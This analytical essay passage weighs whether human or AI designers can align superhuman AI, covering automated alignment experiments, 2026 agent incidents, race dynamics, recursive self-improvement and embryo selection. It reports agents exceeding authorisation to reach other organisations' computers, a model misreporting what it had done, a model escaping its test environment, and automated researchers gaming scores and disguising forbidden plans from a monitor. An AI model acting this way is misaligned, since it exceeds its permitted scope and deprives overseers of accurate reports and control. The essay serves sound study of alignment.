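Search has worked well in AI research because researchers can test a model and quickly see whether a change helped. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that alignment has no equivalent feedback. Developers want to know whether a system would misbehave when it was able to do serious harm, but they can't safely test this directly. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or weaker models with deliberately planted faults, and then judge how well the results apply to the system they care about, with no score to show whether that judgement is right.

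MIRI compares testing an AI system's behavior to choosing someone for a position of great power by watching them play a board game. The candidate knows that the power in the game isn't real and that you are watching. Even a fairly dim candidate could think to behave well until a real opportunity comes along. So a developer can't properly test a theory of how a system will behave until the system has a real chance to take over, and if the theory is wrong, the developer may not get to test another.

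Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach them. They also compare it to computer security, where a defence has to hold against an opponent looking for a case nobody thought of. With an unaligned system, that opponent could be the system itself.

Trained networks are also opaque, which makes this worse. A bridge engineer who can't test a bridge in an earthquake can still calculate the forces on it, but AI developers can't do the same for a network. MIRI adds that training a system not to have dangerous-looking thoughts may only produce one whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect. Developers would then see fewer signs of danger even though the system was just as dangerous.

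Combining many imperfect tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose all five rely on the same assumption, such as that the system can't detect when it is being tested. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the system passes every test as a result, its chance of passing all five is at least 1 in 10. Bowkis and colleagues think that errors of this kind could give researchers confidence in a dangerous system even if every individual result was correct.

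They acknowledge that scientists have often shared the same mistaken belief. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and better theories eventually corrected them, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. But an alignment mistake might be discovered only after a company had acted on it.

### Why the gap may be small

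Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated Yudkowsky for years, agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from failures before then. Researchers can build small examples of alignment faults and study them. They can even study systems that behave well only to deceive their developers, because weaker systems might try this and do it badly.

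Christiano also doubts that systems will jump suddenly from too weak to be dangerous to too strong to control. Developers keep training their systems as the systems become more capable, so they don't need an alignment method that works on a weak system to work unchanged on a far stronger one. Kraus makes a similar point about the space probe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between systems that are safe to test and the first that could kill everyone, but Kraus finds their reasons unclear. If ability rises in small steps, each new system resembles the last closely enough for developers to apply what they have learned.

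The two sides also disagree about what training does to a system's goals. MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who ate well but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that they now satisfy with junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similarly imperfect substitutes for the intended goal. Christiano prefers to compare training with animal breeding, because developers shape the result deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. He expects such breeding to fail eventually, but perhaps only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

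The breeding comparison is the better of the two for systems whose behaviour developers can observe. But breeders select only for what they can see, so a dog that behaves well in front of its owner and steals food when alone would pass most breeders' tests.

Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He therefore accepts that B may be lower than S, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how large the gap is and how much practice people will get while closing it.

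### Checking and producing

Someone who can't solve a crossword can usually confirm that a completed one is right. If alignment research is similar, AI systems can propose alignment methods and people only have to pick out the ones that work. S would then fall from the ability needed to produce a solution to the ability needed to recognise one. Christiano writes that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development.

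John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he describes looking around his house at things he has bought, such as his desk, keyboard and water bottle. He believes that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to have fixed. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which gets rid of heat by blowing indoor air out of the house. This draws warm air in from outside, but a customer standing in front of the machine feels only the cold air. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment work to AI systems to miss flaws in that work in the same way.

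Several readers objected. One said that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. Buyers also put very little effort into checking a water bottle, while a laboratory could spend years checking an alignment method. A careful overseer can also choose tasks whose results are easy to check, or reject whatever they don't understand. Another reader agreed that rejection deals with most doubtful work, but the dangerous cases are those where the overseer feels sure and has missed something.

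How common those cases are depends on who produces the work. A reviewer might receive 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 100 are sound, and accept 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer would then accept 90 sound proposals and 45 bad ones, so two-thirds of the accepted proposals would be sound. If the system producing them had been rewarded for convincing reviewers, the reviewer might accept half of the bad ones. The reviewer would then accept 450 bad proposals along with the 90 sound ones, so only one accepted proposal in six would be sound, and asking for more proposals wouldn't change that proportion.

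Bowkis and colleagues think training on human approval has this effect because it removes only the mistakes people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. For instance, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model. That mistake is easy to fix once someone sees it, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to look for it.

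So Christiano is probably right about work with a clear standard of success, such as a proof or a faster program, and Wentworth's worry applies where people don't know what to look for. Alignment includes both kinds of work. Recent experiments with automated researchers show how well AI systems do when the standard is clear.

### Automated alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tried handing part of the safety work to Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten faults that other researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about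 half an hour and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried.

The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the shares from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, it scores 40%. If it closes nothing on the third, it scores zero, however well it did on the others. This discourages an agent from exploiting the weaknesses of a single test.

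The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also usually helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which the researchers had not used to choose a method.

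Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic's most striking figure is for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

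The comparison was unequal in other ways. The agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each result, while each human idea got one attempt. The geometric mean made this worse for the humans, because a promising idea that failed one test scored zero overall and its author had no chance to fix it. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. They also tested whether human ideas made good starting points for the agents, and found that thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

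The experiment most relevant to thresholds used a weaker system to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. That data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that each generation might be able to align the next, but the two models were only two points apart on the capability index used (156 and 158), the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten chosen faults.

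Other teams have also automated safety research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one way of tricking models into answering harmful requests. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising a smarter machine. A small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to use those labels to train a larger model to perform as well as if the labels had been correct. Two of the researchers had tuned existing methods for seven days and recovered 23% of the performance lost to the bad labels. Nine agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

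But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics question was often right, so the agents could choose it and ignore the small model's labels. In Chen's study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score, but a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed it.

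These experiments suggest that once people have a good way to measure a fault, reducing it takes little more ability than improving anything else that can be scored. They provide much less evidence about faults that nobody has measured, where the case for a high S was strongest. The version of Chen's study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the full paper's title limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

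Human designers still have to decide what to measure, and they need more than one test, because when the agents worked on only one, their methods didn't carry over to others. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated researchers could help here too, by studying how well methods of detecting bad behaviour work. That could lower S further, though judging whether a test measures the right thing is the kind of work that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to check.

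Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and experiments on those faults would be slow.

### Agents that went too far

The record of deployed and experimental systems in 2026 is less encouraging. During the summer, AI systems from across the industry behaved in uncontrolled or unpredictable ways, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. In the best-known incidents, agents exceeded what their developers had authorised and reached other organisations' computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by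 its agents. Outside evaluators also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but did worse on tests of alignment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that it did not always accurately report what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle.

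One would expect this if S were higher than B. The same company, with the same staff and tools, made a model more capable but failed to keep it as well aligned. The trade-off Jain described also resembles MIRI's point about Stockfish, because the persistence that makes an agent useful also leads it to exceed its limits.

Still, OpenAI found the problem before release and cancelled the launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The summer's incidents also gave developers the kind of practice Christiano expected, because the systems were too weak to do irreversible damage and developers learned from what went wrong. Such practice is useful only if the faults of stronger systems are just as visible.

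### Stupidity and haste

A failure is cognitive if the developers would have avoided it by thinking better under the same deadlines and incentives. It is institutional if the same people would have avoided it with more time, a different employer or an agreement with their rivals. The argument about human designers depends on cognitive failures, because cleverer designers could also fail for institutional reasons.

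A race between two developers shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 30 points to a developer and tying is worth 15 to each. Rushing creates a 10% risk of a disaster that would take 100 points from each developer, whoever causes it, so it lowers each one's expected score by 10. The table shows the first developer's expected score.

| First developer's choice | If the second waits | If the second rushes |
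|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15 | −10 |
| Rush | 20 | 5 |

Rushing is better in both columns. The second developer faces the same choice, so both rush and each expects 5 points instead of the 15 they could have had if both had waited. Neither has made a reasoning error, and making them more intelligent would not change the payoffs in the table.

Better judgement does help if the risk is higher than the developers believe. At a 20% risk, rushing while the other waits is worth only 10 points, so a developer does better by waiting if its rival waits. Developers who wrongly think the risk is 10% will rush anyway, which is a cognitive failure. But developers who know the true risk still need to trust each other, because a developer that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too.

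Most of the failures of 2026 are hard to assign to one cause. Nobody seems to know how to make an agent both persistent and obedient, which is a gap in understanding. By contrast, a configuration error gave one OpenAI research model limited internet access in September. People of ordinary intelligence can avoid such errors if they have time to check their work, and the company strengthened its defences during the pause that followed.

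That pause also shows that at least one developer sometimes waits. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development. But OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and pauses of a few weeks would close only a very small gap between B and S. OpenAI also spent the September pause on better containment, which limits the damage an unaligned system can do but doesn't align it.

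MIRI points out that a cautious project can stop without making the others stop. It also describes a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to align superintelligence. At the time, OpenAI said its existing methods would not scale to systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team after a wave of resignations, and the team's former leader, Jan Leike, said the company had given it far too few resources. The people involved had identified the problem correctly, so this failure, at least, was mainly institutional.

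Christiano thinks that companies' ability to build AI without solving alignment makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. He thinks people mostly don't know yet how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard. MIRI is more confident that the present field can't solve the scientific problem, and doubts that money alone would help. Whoever ran a large alignment project would have to recognise the few people able to tell a good proposal from a fatal one, among many with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. Wentworth's air conditioner example illustrates the same difficulty with checking.

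## Whether more intelligent designers would change the outcome

If the limits of human intelligence prevent a safe design, more intelligent designers should help. They could be AI systems that take over the research, or people made more intelligent through medicine or genetics. How much they help depends on how they arrive. In the last section's example, a civilisation had to wait four years between being able to build a smarter-than-human system and being able to make one safe. Designers who double the yearly rise in research ability would cut that wait to two years. A shorter wait is easier to keep to, although rivals would also be moving twice as fast.

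A sudden jump in ability would do more. If, as before, building the system takes an ability of 100 and making it safe takes 120, a research community that jumped from 95 to 125 would skip the years in which it could build only an unsafe system.

### Machines that design machines

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument that AI designers would surpass human ones. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Good's conclusion that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough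 to tell people how to keep it under control.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into a step-by-step proof. It starts with a machine that can design a slightly more intelligent one, and shows that repeating this step leads to superintelligence. The proof depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) describes this as the thesis that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, ten generations raise a score from 100 to 259.

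The thesis could easily be false, because a machine that is 10% more intelligent may face a design problem that has become 20% harder now that its predecessors have made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the matter as a question about returns, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

### How gains add up

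Suppose that a machine's first redesign adds 10 points to its score, and that each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before. After n redesigns, the total gain is:

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total can never exceed 10 / (1 − r). If r is 1, every redesign adds another 10 points.

| r | Gain after 10 redesigns | Gain after 50 redesigns | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
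| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

Chalmers's thesis matches the last row, since a constant 10% improvement makes each gain 1.1 times the previous one. Walsh, an AI researcher, expects something closer to the first row. He observes that AI systems usually improve quickly while easy gains remain and then get stuck, so a machine might improve itself forever and never double its intelligence.

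Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. If the gains are 10, then 10/2, then 10/3 and so on, the total passes 20 at the fourth redesign and eventually passes any number. The mathematics is right, but the total grows extremely slowly. Gaining 100 points takes 12,367 redesigns, which at one a month would take about a thousand years.

How long each redesign takes matters as much as its size. If r is 1 and each redesign takes half as long as the last, starting with one year, the formula allows an unlimited number of redesigns within two years. In practice, redesigns would have to wait for experiments and new chips long before their number grew without limit.

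Yudkowsky took human evolution as a sign that returns do not diminish steeply, because natural selection doesn't seem to have needed more and more time to produce each improvement in our ancestors' minds. This is some evidence about how hard each successive improvement was, although nobody can measure how able *Australopithecus* was. It is much weaker evidence about r, because natural selection didn't become a more intelligent designer over time.

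### Whether humans can start the process

Good's argument begins with a machine that somebody has already built. Walsh objects that its supporters assume people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could set off an intelligence explosion, when that is part of what they need to prove. People might never manage this, or they might build a machine that is smarter than they are but not smart enough to redesign itself.

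This objection fits well with the minimum claim. If humans are only just able to build a smarter-than-human system, the first one may be only just smarter than human, and it would have to design its successor with little more ability than its own designers had. But designers can build machines that are much better than themselves. The people who wrote the first superhuman chess programs were mostly mediocre players, and some of their programs improved until they played far better than any human.

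Yampolskiy himself had raised a similar doubt before he replied to Walsh. People can read their own DNA, which is roughly their source code, but still can't work out how it produces their intelligence. In his reply, he appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple kind of computer can carry out any calculation a person could do step by step with unlimited time and paper. Some writers conclude that human intelligence is a special threshold because it is universal in the same way as a computer. Like Deutsch's argument about universal explainers, this conclusion leaves out how long the calculation takes.

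Walsh warned against confusing being good at a task with being able to improve at it, and noted that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves. Later results offer a better reply to him, because they show that the two abilities are less separate than he supposed. By 2025, a neural network had produced a learning rule that beat many handwritten ones, and AlphaEvolve had shortened the training of the Gemini models that it ran on. People organised both projects, so neither was an intelligence explosion.

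### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4 ("leads"), Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it did at least a large part of the task under closer direction. None of the measured work reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

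Claude's share of the work may not match its share of the progress, because it may be leading the tasks that matter least. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

Measuring the speed of progress avoids the first problem but brings others. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

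METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings in November. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

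These figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement in August. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, then AI alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

This is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster too. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9,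 and says the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

At least some of the acceleration may have come from human researchers rather than AI ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers thought of and which work through a problem at length before answering. So a speed-up of roughly this size is likely, but how much of it comes from AI researchers is still a guess.

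### Good engineers who gave up too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a kind of work that benchmark scores miss. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and a separate computing budget to produce a paper on each. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

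The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like the original authors', then abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they were right. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

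The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues set up for them never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. In principle, developers could train agents against a reviewer like this one. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or just rejects everything.

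Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are well known for doubting forecasts of rapid AI progress, were among the organisers. But the group published its predictions as well as its results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the agents did better than that. A second attempt at one paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models, and nobody has yet published the same test on them.

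### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

AI can speed up research without causing an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. In their model this requires:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

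The first term is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Both have been tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They estimate the third term, how much better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch index, at 6.5. The middle term must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

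One test compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, AI tools were not clearly making engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

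METR's later report includes a higher figure from informal polls in October, in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. It had made similar criticisms in May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that readers could learn little about the level of risk from a staff survey. The internal model is also presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the gain per point.

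By this calculation, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. But the value of each point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a similar model that progress can be rapid even below the threshold for amplifying itself. It also finds that the field as a whole can pass this threshold when no single company does, if companies share their improvements.

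Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stall. If AI can improve only some of the processes that training requires, the others limit the total gain, just as waiting for experiments limits a faster thinker. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, so the limiting processes will tend to be those whose results are hard to judge.

This limit matters more for safety than for capability. AI systems like today's, used as researchers, could greatly speed up scored tasks while adding little to the judgement that alignment may require. Developers would then build a dangerous system sooner but learn how to make it safe at about the old pace. Suppose that at the old pace a dangerous system was eight years away and a way to make it safe was six. If only capability research doubles in speed, the dangerous system arrives in four years and the safety method arrives two years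 after that.

In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, or 12% counting only research done by AI. Business Today notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research needs people more than computers.

### A designer that keeps changing

Given these measurements, "human designers" is becoming a less accurate description. Anthropic's staff and tens of thousands of Claude agents design the company's next model together. As a group, they have far more working memory than any one person and can read far more code, and their abilities change every few months. Evidence about what unaided humans can hold in mind is therefore less relevant to AI design each year.

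People still choose the goals and tests and decide when to release a system, so their limits now matter most in those decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. As AI does more of the work, people must either judge more of it in the same amount of time or let AI judge it for them.

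The first designers also influence the later ones. If people train a system with a fault in its goals, and that system does most of the work on its successor, the successor may inherit the fault or acquire a new one. Suppose that each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals. The chance that the goals survive ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance that they survive never falls below about 90%, however long the chain becomes. More intelligent designers would make up for the mistakes of the first ones only if they could find the faults and had the goal of fixing them, which depends on how the first designers built their successors.

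### Making people more intelligent

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to superintelligence development, and they see enhancing human intelligence as one of the more promising ways to use the time. They think alignment needs researchers who can tell which of their own ideas will fail before they try them. An enhanced person would also start with a human brain and human motives, which people understand far better than they understand a trained network.

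Much of the discussion is about embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a genetic predictor of its future test scores, of the same kind that Akbari and colleagues applied to ancient skeletons. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest prediction. On average, it should exceed a randomly chosen embryo from the same couple by:

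gain = 15 × √(v / 2) × i

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and v is the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictor explains. The formula halves v because embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much genetically as unrelated people. The last term, i, is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

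| Share of differences explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used the bottom row in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that geneticists had found nearly all the common variants that affect intelligence, and a predictor that good still doesn't exist. With the predictors available in 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of about 2.5 points, close to the top left of the table. In 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was privately promising clients more than six points and offering to test up to 100 embryos. The formula gives almost six points for 100 embryos with a predictor that explains only 5% of the variance, so the company's claim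 would require far more embryos than most couples can produce, but not much better genetic predictors.

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points, which is about as much as present-day embryo selection does.

A small rise in average intelligence can produce a larger proportional increase in the number of exceptional people. If everyone's IQ rose by 2.5 points, about 1.7 times as many people would exceed the level that one person in a thousand reaches now. With a rise of 11.5 points, about ten times as many would. But few parents use IVF. If 2% of a generation came from selected embryos, the number of people above that level would rise by about 1.5% with the smaller gain and 18% with the larger. A university could probably increase its number of exceptional people by as much by recruiting more widely.

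Any such gain would also come late. A child conceived in 2026 would be unlikely to do original research before about 2050. Shulman and Bostrom discuss fitting several rounds of selection into a few years by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo and combining them to make new embryos. They thought five rounds might add as much as 65 IQ points, which would produce people unlike any who have lived. Researchers have raised healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but no human child. Even if the method already worked in humans, the children would have to grow up before they could do research.

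Editing the genes of adults would avoid that delay, and two writers on LessWrong, GeneSmith and kman, argued in 2023 that it might be possible. It would require hundreds of precise changes in a large share of the brain's neurons, which nobody has come close to doing. Many of the relevant genes may also act before birth or in childhood, so changing them in a 30-year-old might have no effect.

### Objections to selecting embryos

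The formula probably overstates what parents would get. Saskia Selzam and colleagues reported in 2019 that genetic predictors of cognitive traits work less well between siblings than between strangers. A predictor partly picks up advantages that run in families, such as educated parents, and these are the same for every embryo a couple has. Predictors also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data comes from Europeans. The chosen embryo may also fail to implant, and then the parents have to use the next-best one.

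Individual results also vary widely around the average gain because of chance. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.5, two siblings differ by 12 points on average, so unpredicted differences will often outweigh a gain of three points. Karavani and colleagues tested this for height, which is much easier to predict than intelligence. In families with up to 20 children, the child with the highest genetic score was the tallest only a quarter of the time.

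Some objections are moral. In 2021, the European Society of Human Genetics called the use of such predictors on embryos "unproven" and "unethical". Critics fear that it will treat children as products, give wealthy families another advantage, and revive the attitudes of the eugenics movement, which sterilised people against their will. By contrast, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents ought to choose the child who can expect the best life. His argument is about the child's own good, so it gives only limited support to a plan to produce more alignment researchers. A person selected for that purpose would also be free to choose a different career.

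Enhanced people would not necessarily use their greater intelligence well either. They could join the companies racing to build smarter-than-human AI, and might be better at making systems powerful than at making them safe.

### Time instead of ability

Embryo selection can help only if nobody builds smarter-than-human AI for at least 25 years, because the selected children must first grow up and train. Ordinary researchers could use those years too. If they needed 20 years to complete the necessary safety research, they would finish before the first selected children had completed their training. Enhancement would change the outcome only if ordinary researchers needed more than 25 years to do that research, or could not finish it however long they had.

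People have often needed more time, rather than more intelligence, to solve a problem. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no cube is the sum of two cubes of positive whole numbers, and that the same holds for every higher power. Many great mathematicians tried and failed to prove it. Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994, using ideas that other people had developed for different purposes, mostly in the twentieth century. It is hard to believe that a somewhat cleverer seventeenth-century mathematician could have found his proof.

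But waiting doesn't help by itself. European scholars taught for centuries that objects fall at speeds proportional to their weight, as Aristotle had claimed, because few of them tested it. If alignment researchers have no good way to find out that they are wrong, they could spend another 25 years writing papers that repeat the same mistake. More intelligent researchers might notice the mistake by thinking harder, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, but those researchers would also have little feedback to learn from.

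During a pause, researchers could study existing systems thoroughly and train far more people to do so. Christiano hopes researchers will learn from a series of small failures, but that learning would be slower because they couldn't observe faults that appear only in stronger systems.

Faster AI research makes each year of delay harder to obtain and more valuable. When research moves twice as fast, AI advances as much during two years of lawmaking as it used to in four. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump responded to the September calls for a slower pace by rejecting new rules and calling fears about the technology "a hoax". At the time, METR's investigators were inside Anthropic collecting the data that showed its progress had nearly doubled in speed.

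Delaying AI development for decades would require developers to agree to stop racing each other, and more intelligent designers would face the same race. Embryo selection for intelligence can't replace that agreement, because its benefits would come only after the agreement had lasted a generation.
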